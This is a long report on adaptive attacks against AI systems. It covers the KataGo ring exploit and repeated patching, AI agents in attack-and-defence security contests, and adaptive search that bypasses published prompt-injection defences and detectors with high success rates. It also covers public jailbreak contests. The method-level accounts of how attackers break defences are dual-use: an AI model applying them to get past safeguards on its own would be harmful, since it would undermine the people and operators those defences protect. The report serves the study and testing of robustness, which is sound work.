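The same attacker also beat the unpatched program in 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at a million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where KataGo needs over an hour per move on good home hardware. The serious weakness therefore existed before the patch. The first attacker didn't find it because it already won nearly every game by passing. An organiser may have to repair a target's worst weakness first to find the second-worst.

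The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. In the simplified position below, X is KataGo, O is the attacker and dots are empty points.

```
. O O . O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O . O X O
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

KataGo's ring of sixteen stones has only one liberty, the gap at the top. If the attacker plays there, it captures all sixteen. The attacker's eight stones inside the ring also have only one liberty, in the centre. If it is KataGo's turn, it can play there, capture those eight stones and save the ring.

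Real games have larger rings and longer races. KataGo's last chance to save the game came about six moves before the capture in a sample of games at 1,600 visits, and about eight moves before in a sample at ten million visits. Until that point, the rescue is often simple enough that someone who has played for a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere, typically estimating its chance of winning at over 99%. That estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

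According to Wu, the network estimates how safe a group is by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information returns to where it began, and the network can't detect that it has already been there. It therefore counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the ring as very safe. In the diagram, it would count the gap at the top again on every lap.

An experiment supports part of this explanation. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game so that the ring was no longer closed. The change didn't affect who was winning or what the best move was, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The ring shape therefore causes the error, though the experiment doesn't prove that it does so through double counting.

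Self-play could miss this because closed rings are rare in normal games. Both players also use the same network, so neither favors moves that set the trap or punish the other for entering it. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, an online essay about the exploit, estimates that such positions made up much less than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games, too few for the network to learn a general method. Some people in the computer Go community already knew that these networks misjudged rings, but nobody had shown that an opponent could force one in game after game.

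More search helps KataGo, but not enough to remove the weakness. The researchers took five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, each from the last moment when it could still have won. They then gave it a billion visits to choose a move, and it chose a losing move in all five.

The attack also needed a lot of training before it worked against KataGo with search. Early in training, the attacker already beat KataGo without search, using a different trick that only sometimes involved a ring, but it won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the training needed to reach this stage at 164 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), about 7% of the eventual 2,223. A test that ended there would have suggested that search was a good defence.

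### A person learns the exploit

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the same way without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. The games followed the server's normal conditions for human players.

He then gave the program head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would beat practically any opponent. He also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

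To beat the program, Pelrine first places a small group that looks lost, so that the program surrounds it and forms a ring. He then surrounds the ring, usually from a distance. Finally, he removes the ring's liberties until it can't escape, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a guide for human players, advises them to start the capturing race even when the liberty count suggests they will lose, because the program will usually play somewhere else.

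Pelrine's fourteen wins in fifteen games are strong evidence of a repeatable weakness, since even a cautious estimate puts the chance of winning at over 68%. But nobody repaired the program between games, so the record shows what one informed person could do against a fixed target. Other players soon repeated the attack against three more strong programs, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

Pelrine could apply the exploit more widely than the program that discovered it, because he understood the general idea and could adjust. Without further training, the attacking program won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, but these programs kept playing different moves.

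No person had found the exploit in the three years since KataGo's release, although many professionals used the program to practise and to analyse their games. They were trying to play well, and it is bad Go to build a trap that any decent player would see. The attacking program did not avoid such moves. The researchers put it on the same public server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The program was at some disadvantage against people because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much.

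The attacker beats KataGo, which beats every professional, yet a novice beats the attacker. An organiser who chose attackers by their Go rating would have invited the professionals and rejected the one player that could win. A contest could instead use a program to search for strange failures over a long period, and people to study what it finds and try it on other systems. The people also provide a check, because an exploit that a person can learn is more likely to matter in practice than one that depends on an exact sequence of moves.

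### Training on known attacks

In December 2022 Wu began to repair KataGo. He picked positions from the attacker's games, spent hours adding variations by hand, and set about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from them. He wrote that he would "see if that tiny rate has any effect". The training worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against the new version, even though that version used only 32 visits.

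Wang and colleagues then resumed training their attacker against repaired versions of KataGo. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits and to 17.5%, over 40 games, at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but built them at the side of the board instead of in the corner. It had also become more specialised, and its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97.3% to 56%.

Wu continued the repair, adding more positions as players found new kinds of ring. Tseng and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, tested the version from December 2023. It never lost to the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, again by capturing rings.

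A second new attacker found a different weakness, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift exploit. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, playing as if it could immediately take one back. But the attacker has arranged the board so that recapturing would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. As a result, a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, after training with 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

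In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of the work, Wu suggests that this happens because the shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where giving up the stones is nearly always harmless because the moves come in a different order. When he changed the rule about repeated positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, so it hadn't learned that the rule could matter here. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so more search fixes it more easily than it fixes the ring problem.

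In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks. By May the ring attacker's success rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which built longer and larger rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The last attacker took little new computing power to train because it built on earlier attackers. The new training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Including the training it inherited, the total was 9%. Someone who has kept the previous attacker may therefore need very little computing power to train the next one.

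The 65% and 75% don't show that the repairs made KataGo worse, because they come from attackers with different training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier attacker had settled on an unusually narrow kind of ring. Even so, each round of repair stopped the attacks it included but left KataGo open to another of the same general type.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu mainly wanted a strong program for ordinary games, so he used few attack positions. Tseng and colleagues tested a more intensive defence. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original attacker, then trained the two in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the attacker until it was winning again or had used up its budget.

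KataGo usually learned quickly, soon winning over 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on, and it still played well against all the earlier ones. But the ninth attacker, trained after the last repair, won 59% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. That attacker's training used 26% as much computing power as the final defender's, which includes the computing power used to train the attackers it practiced against.

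All nine attackers used rings, varying mainly the ring's size and position and the shape of the group inside it. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop the others, but KataGo had to learn to stop each variation more or less separately.

The nine rounds also made the defender weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final defender lost 66% of games to the KataGo version it had started from, though it was still clearly superhuman.

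Tseng and colleagues then trained two attackers directly against the final defender, skipping the eight versions in between. One started from an early stage of the original attacker, before it had learned to capture rings, and the other from the finished original.

| Attacker against the final defender | At 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | Share of the defender's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
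| Began from the early stage | 81% | 4% | 5% |
| Began from the finished original | 91% | 5% | 9% |
| Ninth attacker, trained through every round | – | 59% | 26% |

The attacker that had followed the target through every repair did far better than the other two at high search. Its experience could explain this, which would favour contests where attackers return repeatedly. But it also had three to five times as much training, and Tseng and colleagues can't separate the two causes. They also warn against extrapolating from a flat training curve, since the original attacker made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days and then improved abruptly.

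Repairing the defender took much less compute than attacking it. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the defender. The fourth attacker needed 1,195 GPU-days, and the repair that followed took 12. An operator who sees each attack and can patch at once might keep ahead of an attacker with similar compute for some time. This doesn't help an operator who learns of an attack only after it has done serious damage.

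### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other beaten programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points of the board, layer by layer. Wu had suggested that this design might have caused the losses, because such a network could learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a new Go program with a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

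Their program played at roughly the level of a top professional with 32,768 visits and, by their estimate, at a superhuman level with 65,536. The original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games against the program at 65,536 visits, again using rings.

The attacker's additional training took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the target's total, a far larger share than the attacks on KataGo needed. Including the training it had inherited, the attacker used 467% as much computing power as the target. That percentage is so high partly because the target had trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo.

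The experiment rules out convolution as the only cause. It is weaker evidence of how well a transformer could be repaired, because this one had never trained on ring positions. Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might do better. They now suspect self-play, since an opponent with the same blind spots does little to push a program to explore them.

### Old attacks and new attackers

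The next table shows how each version did against an existing attack and against an attacker trained to beat that version. Visits are in brackets.

| Target | Existing attack wins | Newly trained attacker wins | New attacker's computing power, share of target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
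| KataGo after nine rounds | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Transformer program | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

If the researchers had only replayed old attackers, they would have declared every one of these programs almost completely safe.

Wu thinks there are too many kinds of ring to find them one at a time. Rings differ in size and in how tightly their stones are connected. The group inside may be safe, lost or undecided, and the surrounding stones and the number of liberties on each side also vary. He thinks an attacker will find one or two combinations that work, somewhat by chance, and then perfect those without discovering the many others. The number of exploits an attacker reports is therefore a poor guide to how many exist. Several attackers with different starting points would give a better estimate.

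Tseng and colleagues are less pessimistic about the long run. Since known attacks are easy to stop, they think that training against a large enough collection of them might eventually protect against all attacks, if someone finds a faster way to produce varied attackers. They also suggest a defence that updates while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. Neither team tested such a defence. In every experiment, one side stayed frozen while the other trained, so the Go results are not direct evidence about a target that changes during an attack.

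The repairs made the exploits harder for people to use. Pelrine had beaten the unrepaired program when it used 100,000 visits per move, but when he beat the repaired December 2023 version in March 2024, it was using only one. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, exploiting the program at higher visit counts requires greater precision, which people find difficult to learn.

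### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers kept training and releasing new versions, including a major transformer-based network in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* credits this network with stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but AI Sensei sells Go analysis that uses KataGo, and its judgement concerns ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues' 78% can't be applied to the new network, because their transformer was much weaker and had no training on rings. Finding out whether the new network still has the weakness would require training a new attacker against it. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

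In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo two games to one. He began each game with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, Shin had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

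Shin lost the first game badly and changed his approach for the second. He chose a long, complicated opening that fills much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. He avoided unnecessary fights and won by 4.5 points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that KataGo opened differently in the third game and Shin won by 11.5 points. Go programs can vary their openings from game to game, so the different opening doesn't prove that anyone had adjusted the program.

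Like the poker professionals, Shin adapted between sessions, but he did so to protect his head start. The reports describe no attempt to build a ring. Shin, the best player in the world, needed two extra stones to win this match, while Pelrine, an amateur who knew the exploit, had given KataGo nine stones and won. Pelrine played a version from before the repairs took effect, so we can't infer from his result whether the exploit would have helped Shin.

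## What do security competitions add?

Nine rounds of repair made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, but the researchers found this only because they tested for it separately. Some security competitions include such side effects in the score. Teams patch their own computer systems while rivals attack them, and they lose points whenever a patch stops a system from working properly.

In most of these competitions, the AI system is a player and the target is an ordinary computer, though people also hold contests to attack language models. Among AI players, an agent that defends a network comes closest to being a target itself, because the attackers win by making it fail.

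### Puzzles and opponents

In a capture-the-flag competition, or CTF, teams earn points by obtaining flags, secret strings that the organisers hide in vulnerable systems. Most CTFs are puzzle-style, or "jeopardy", contests, in which every team gets the same list of tasks, such as a program to reverse-engineer or a website to break into. A website may respond to an attacker's commands, but nobody repairs it after a break-in.

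In an attack-and-defence CTF, all teams run the same vulnerable services, and each team patches its own copies while trying to steal flags from the others'. A team that finds a hole in a rival's service therefore knows that its own copy has the same hole. An attack that works in the morning may fail in the afternoon because the other team has found and patched the hole.

A puzzle contest can run for weeks without opponents adapting to each other. Pointer Overflow 2025 stayed open for 64 days. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that their company's agent, CAI, joined on day 51, solved 44 tasks in its first eight and a half hours and finished 21st of 635 teams. Joining late gave CAI less time but no other disadvantage, since the tasks were the same as on the first day. In an attack-and-defence contest, it would have faced opponents who had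 been patching their systems for seven weeks.

### Scoring one round

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules for short attack-and-defence matches between AI agents. Each team has one agent that attacks and one that defends. A match has 20 one-minute rounds, and an automatic checker tests every service once per round.

An attacker earns 100 points for the user flag, which it can read once it has an ordinary account on the opponent's machine, and 200 for the root flag, which requires full control. A team earns 13 points for each round in which its own service passes the check. It loses 5 if the service is down or only partly working, and 10 if a flag is missing or altered.

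Suppose that in round 8, team A steals team B's user flag. Team B's defender patches the hole too late to prevent the theft, and the patch breaks the login page.

| Round 8 | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags captured | +100 | 0 |
| Service check | +13 | −5 |
| Total | +113 | −5 |

With a working patch, team B would have scored 13 instead of −5, so it loses 18 points each round the login page is broken. If the defender notices and restores the old version after two rounds, the team loses 36 points. If the page stays broken for all 13 rounds until the end, the team loses 13 × 18 = 234 points, more than the root flag is worth.

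A defender may still gain by breaking its own service. If team A is about to take both flags, worth 300 points, team B can shut everything down and lose only 18 points a round. Shutting down is the better choice whenever 16 or fewer rounds remain. The deductions alone wouldn't prevent this, which is presumably why the rules also forbid defenders from blocking all incoming connections. Players will look for such loopholes, so an organiser who wants to reward useful repairs has to check for them before the contest starts.

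CAIBench places its flags at the start and counts each one only once. Once an attacker steals a flag, the defender gains nothing by patching the vulnerability the attacker used, unless it also leads to the other flag. Many attack-and-defence contests plant new flags every round, so a team keeps losing points while a vulnerability stays open, and a late patch still helps.

### The machines of 2016

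DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a large contest of this type without human players in August 2016. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, seven machines looked for flaws in programs they had never seen, attacked one another's copies and patched their own. For each program, DARPA multiplied three scores, which measured how well the program still worked, how secure it was and how successfully the machine attacked rivals' copies, so a machine that secured a program by breaking it scored zero for that program. Installing a patch took the program out of service for a round, and rivals could download the patched version and study it.

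Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It then competed against 14 human teams in the attack-and-defence CTF at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and finished last. Mayhem predates language models, so its defeat is not evidence of what an AI agent could do there today.

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, kept the repairs but dropped the attacks between teams. According to *SelfOp* (2026), the finalists' systems found 86% of the competition's vulnerabilities and patched 68% of those. DARPA published four of the seven systems on the day it announced the results, so anyone entering a later contest could practise against them.

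### AI agents in puzzle contests

Companies and researchers have entered AI agents in many puzzle contests since early 2025. Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven security competitions in 2025, five of them puzzle contests. Tang, Janis and colleagues ran a 24-hour university event with 17 new tasks and tested 12 autonomous agents on the same tasks (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026).

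| Contest | AI entrant | Solved | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF 2025, for high-school students | Claude | 32 of 41 tasks | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs Human 2025 | Claude | 19 of 20 tasks | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF 2025 | Claude | none | – |
| DEF CON qualifier 2025 | Claude | none | – |
| Airbnb 2025, for technology companies | Claude | 15 of 30 tasks | 39th of about 180 |
| Cyber Apocalypse 2025 | CAI | 20 of 62 tasks | 859th of 8,129 |
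| Neurogrid 2025, AI teams only | CAI | 41 of 45 flags | 1st of 155 |
| University event | Best of 12 agents | 4,900 of 7,700 points | 2nd |

Final places can be misleading. CAI was 22nd at Cyber Apocalypse after three hours, when its operators switched it off, and other teams overtook it during the remaining days. The Decoder reports that CAI still finished ahead of about 90% of all teams, but only in the top 21% of active teams. The second place at the university event was the best result among 12 combinations of agent and model, and someone entering a single agent wouldn't have known in advance which combination to choose.

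The Airbnb contest is more informative about how much extra time helps. Claude solved 13 tasks in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more over the next two days. Claude's results are also more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

The human teams that Tang and colleagues studied changed their approach during the event. Many had planned to work alongside an AI assistant, but under time pressure they increasingly handed it whole tasks. This often went badly for less experienced players, who gave the assistant too little information or kept asking the same question in the hope of a better answer. The autonomous agents, the best of which cost $96 to run, wrote their own instructions and avoided that problem.

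People still had an advantage on the hardest tasks in 2026. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a comparison in which AI-assisted teams solved the easiest tasks at more than twice the rate of human teams. Their advantage was largest on medium tasks and shrank on the hardest. In August, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that, among the top teams, AI-assisted teams were faster but the best human team solved more. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reported that an AI entrant came 18th in the general division at the Codegate finals in Seoul in July.

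Fresh tasks matter in all of these events. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a comparison between live contests and older, published tasks. After the researchers who made the comparison removed 71 cases in which a model had apparently remembered an answer, the average success rate fell by 29 percentage points. The survey also describes an agent that won a live university contest against 21 other teams, so memory doesn't explain every good result.

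*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) argues that agents have changed what a puzzle contest measures. Players have long used software tools, but they had to find the vulnerability and plan the attack themselves. An agent can do both, leaving the player to check its answers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues therefore want organisers to move to attack-and-defence contests. They have a commercial interest, since their company, Alias Robotics, makes CAI, but the argument holds without it because a list of tasks can't test how a player responds to an opponent.

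### Fifteen minutes of attack and defence

In a second paper titled *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 attack-and-defence matches of 15 minutes each. Both teams used Claude Sonnet 4, with one agent attacking and another defending. Each match gave one result per team, for a total of 46.

| What the team achieved | Share of 46 results |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
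| Patched at least one vulnerability | 54.3% |
| Patched, and kept its own service fully working | 23.9% |
| Patched, kept the service working and suffered no break-in | 15.2% |

In the first two rows, the defenders look clearly better than the attackers. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, BountyBench, on which agents were also better at patching than at breaking in. But more than half of the successful patchers failed to keep their service fully working, and the defenders' lead disappeared once Balassone and colleagues required them to do so.

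They conclude that attack and defence are close to equal under these conditions, but the data are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first and third rows runs from a 14-point lead for defence to a 22-point lead for attack. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) go further and cite the matches as refuting the claim that AI favours attackers. A test that finds no significant difference can't refute that claim, especially when the two jobs weren't equally hard. The defending agent had the administrator's password to its own machine, while the attacking agent had only an address. People also stepped in when agents got stuck.

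Twelve of the 23 matches ended in draws, most often with no flags taken and both services working throughout. In ten of the other eleven, the team whose service worked better won, and captured flags decided the remaining match. Teams could earn up to 200 points for keeping their service available. On average, each team missed about 41 of these points and lost only about 17 points to captured flags.

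In one match, a team that had found and patched nothing beat a team that had patched a vulnerability, by 200 points to 171. In another, both teams patched, nobody broke in, and the final score was 50 to 0 because the services had been failing for most of the match. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote login. Patches weren't the only cause of the failures, since both services also failed in two matches where neither team had patched anything.

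Leaving the machine alone was often the better way to win these matches, because the attackers were weak and the repairs were risky. An operator who saw only the 54% would miss this and think the agents were good at repairs. Against stronger attackers, leaving the machine alone would no longer be the better choice, so the same agent with the same patching policy may win one contest and lose the next.

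Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found similar service failures in their 20-minute matches. Their company's model, alias1, won on two machines against GPT-5, tied on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two. They treat these shares of wins as success rates of 20% to 40% and compare them with scores of 70% to 89% on written tests of security knowledge. That comparison is unsound because a win depends on the opponent. Two teams that defended perfectly would tie on every machine, and each would have a success rate of zero.

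In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, some teams' attacking and defending agents shared a map of possible attack routes, which a separate program analysed to suggest good moves for each agent. These teams beat ordinary ones two to one. They also beat teams whose two agents had separate guidance, by 3.7 to one. The second result makes sense when both teams run the same services, because the defender can use what the attacker learns about the opponent's machine to decide what to repair on its own.

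These matches gave agents little chance to learn about their opponents, because each team had only about 15 minutes on a machine and the matches weren't sessions of a longer contest. By contrast, the attacking agent in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* kept everything it had learned and won almost every round. The set-ups differ too much to say how much memory contributed to the gap in results, but near-equal results over 15 minutes are a poor guide to how a contest lasting weeks would turn out.

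### Two days against a human red team

The other two competitions Anthropic entered were rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams only defend. The organisers supply a human red team that attacks the students' networks and can change its methods as it goes. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in an eight-hour qualifier in February 2025, and 6th of 9 in a 16-hour regional final held over two days in March.

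Claude had some advantages over the human teams. The red team attacked it less hard in the qualifier, and in the regional final it didn't have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras. It also had a handicap in the qualifier, because Anthropic's staff had accidentally given it an outdated tool for running commands.

The model stayed fixed because two days is too short to retrain one, but the staff could change its instructions during the event, so both they and the attackers could adapt. In the regional final, Claude kept its services running through some attacks that did more damage to the human teams.

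Claude's stranger failures involved memory. Claude can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when it neared the limit, it wrote a summary of its progress and a new copy continued from that summary. One server showed everyone who logged in an animated aquarium made of text characters. The animation used up most of the text Claude could process, and the summary left out the goal of logging in, so the next copy didn't pursue it. Claude never got into that server. During the qualifier, it eventually abandoned its work and began producing philosophical musings.

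A ten-minute puzzle probably wouldn't expose either fault. A red team that noticed the first could exploit it by putting long, useless text wherever Claude was likely to look. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone tried this.

Sixth place out of nine doesn't show how well Claude adapted. A defender that started with a well-secured network and never learned anything could finish in the same place as one that started badly and improved. Telling them apart would require an hour-by-hour record of which services failed and whether attacks that worked on the first day worked again on the second. Anthropic gives only the final places and a general description.

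### A network with nobody defending it

AI models' skill at cyberattacks has grown quickly in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the institute moved towards ranges partly because it had found limits in CTF tests. A range requires a long chain of steps across many machines, so it is closer to a real intrusion than a single puzzle is.

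In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small and weakly defended company. The AI Security Institute then built harder simulations. In December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the hardest one, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to find unintended routes. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

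GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

This is strong evidence of skill at attack, and it makes Claude's failures in the hardest puzzle contests of 2025 look dated. It provides little evidence of how a model would perform against an opponent who responds, because Zero Energy had no active defenders to notice the intruder, close the route it was using or change the passwords it had stolen. A model may change its plan many times when a network blocks its first attempts, but the network's defences do not change, just as KataGo did not change while an attacker trained against it.

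A live defender could make the task harder in ways that the 12 runs don't measure. If someone is watching the network, an attacker that makes a lot of noise may lose its access after a few minutes. A defender might also make the task easier, as the agents that broke their own services did. The institute could keep the range and the model the same, add a defending team to half of the runs, and compare the success rates to see how much a defence that responds adds to one that doesn't. To learn whether the attacker also adapts, it would have to let the model face the same defenders again with its notes from the previous session, and compare its performance with that of a copy that started without the notes.

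## What happens when a language model is attacked for days or weeks?

Attackers who can study a language model's defences and keep trying have nearly always found a way past them. The evidence comes from public competitions, paid bounties and programs that automate the attacker's work. In most of these, only the attackers adapt, so the results are better evidence about fixed defences than about defences that operators repair as attacks continue.

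### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tried to break 12 defences that other teams had published. Those teams had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, usually after testing against a fixed set of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% for most of the 12.

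Three of the defences add wording to the model's instructions, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Another three retrain the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate detector that blocks suspicious text. The last two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel, for example, prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while reading the suspect text, and treats failure to do so as a sign of attack.

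All the attackers, human or automated, followed the same loop:

1. Propose one or more attacks.
2. Score them by how close they came to working.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method for proposing attacks, then start again.

In the search program, a language model proposes new attacks after reading earlier ones and their results. A second model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, because "failed" alone would not help the first model improve its attacks. The program keeps a varied pool of attacks as well as the best one, and can query the target up to 800 times. Another program uses reinforcement learning, which updates the attacking model itself to favor attacks that scored well. It runs 32 separate sessions of five attempts for each case. Human attackers also adapt, by watching what the target does and rewriting their text.

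The next table shows results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office work and some of the text it reads contains hidden instructions. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
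| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (secret second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a useless defence tested on that model would have received a perfect score.

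Some defences did make the search less successful. PIGuard cut the search's success rate against Gemini from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini's defences, but they didn't test this.

The other five defences did no better. Attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model retrained to resist hidden instructions, and 98% against RPO, which adds protective wording. They succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which also retrain the model. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker could make the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

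The attacking programs sometimes learned to exploit the scorer instead of the target. Against StruQ, one raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which achieved nothing useful. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

The study shows the combined effect of effort and adaptation but doesn't separate them. The template was a single attack, while the search program could make hundreds of attempts and learn from each. An attacker that learned nothing but had a 0.2% chance of success on each of 800 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.998⁸⁰⁰, or about 80%. Separating the two effects would require another attacker that makes the same number of attempts without seeing the results, like the control that Jain and colleagues ran on a small scale.

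The results for MELON suggest how much it helps an attacker to know how a defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without this information and in 95% with a full description of the defence.

### People and programs on the same targets

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with 40 challenges, over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's actions before revising their attacks. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. The scoring and prizes gave people a reason to return to challenges they had already beaten, but mainly to shorten their attacks, not to look for other weaknesses.

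The search program and the participants both attacked 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 combinations broken |
|---|---|
| Fixed template | 0% |
| Search program | 69% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| All participants together | 100% |

A combination counted toward the 100% if anyone broke it, so the comparison is between up to several hundred people and one run of a program. Only three people tried all 29, and one of them did slightly better than the program while the other two did worse. The program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would help it a great deal. The crowd's advantage may therefore come from having many different starting points rather than from people being better at attacking.

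Success rates for individual submissions are harder to interpret, because when attackers choose their own targets, the rates depend on who attacks as well as on the defence. With the PromptGuard detector switched on, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% when it was off. The detector only blocks text, so it is unlikely to have made the model easier to fool. More likely, different people attempted the two versions, or attackers had practised on one before trying the other.

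### What the public contests allowed

Other public contests differ in who could adapt, and in what counted as an attempt or a success.

| Contest | Length | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Did the target change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML, 2024 | – | 163 registered teams | 137,063 chats | 5,461 | Not once attacks began |
| Tensor Trust | Open-ended | – | 563,349 attacks | – | Yes, whenever a player chose |
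| Anthropic's bounty | – | 405 invited | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | One prototype system |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | 8 weeks, then 5 | 839 | 461,640 submissions | About 3,000 distinct attacks | Yes, between phases |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | 30 days | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | New tasks each week |
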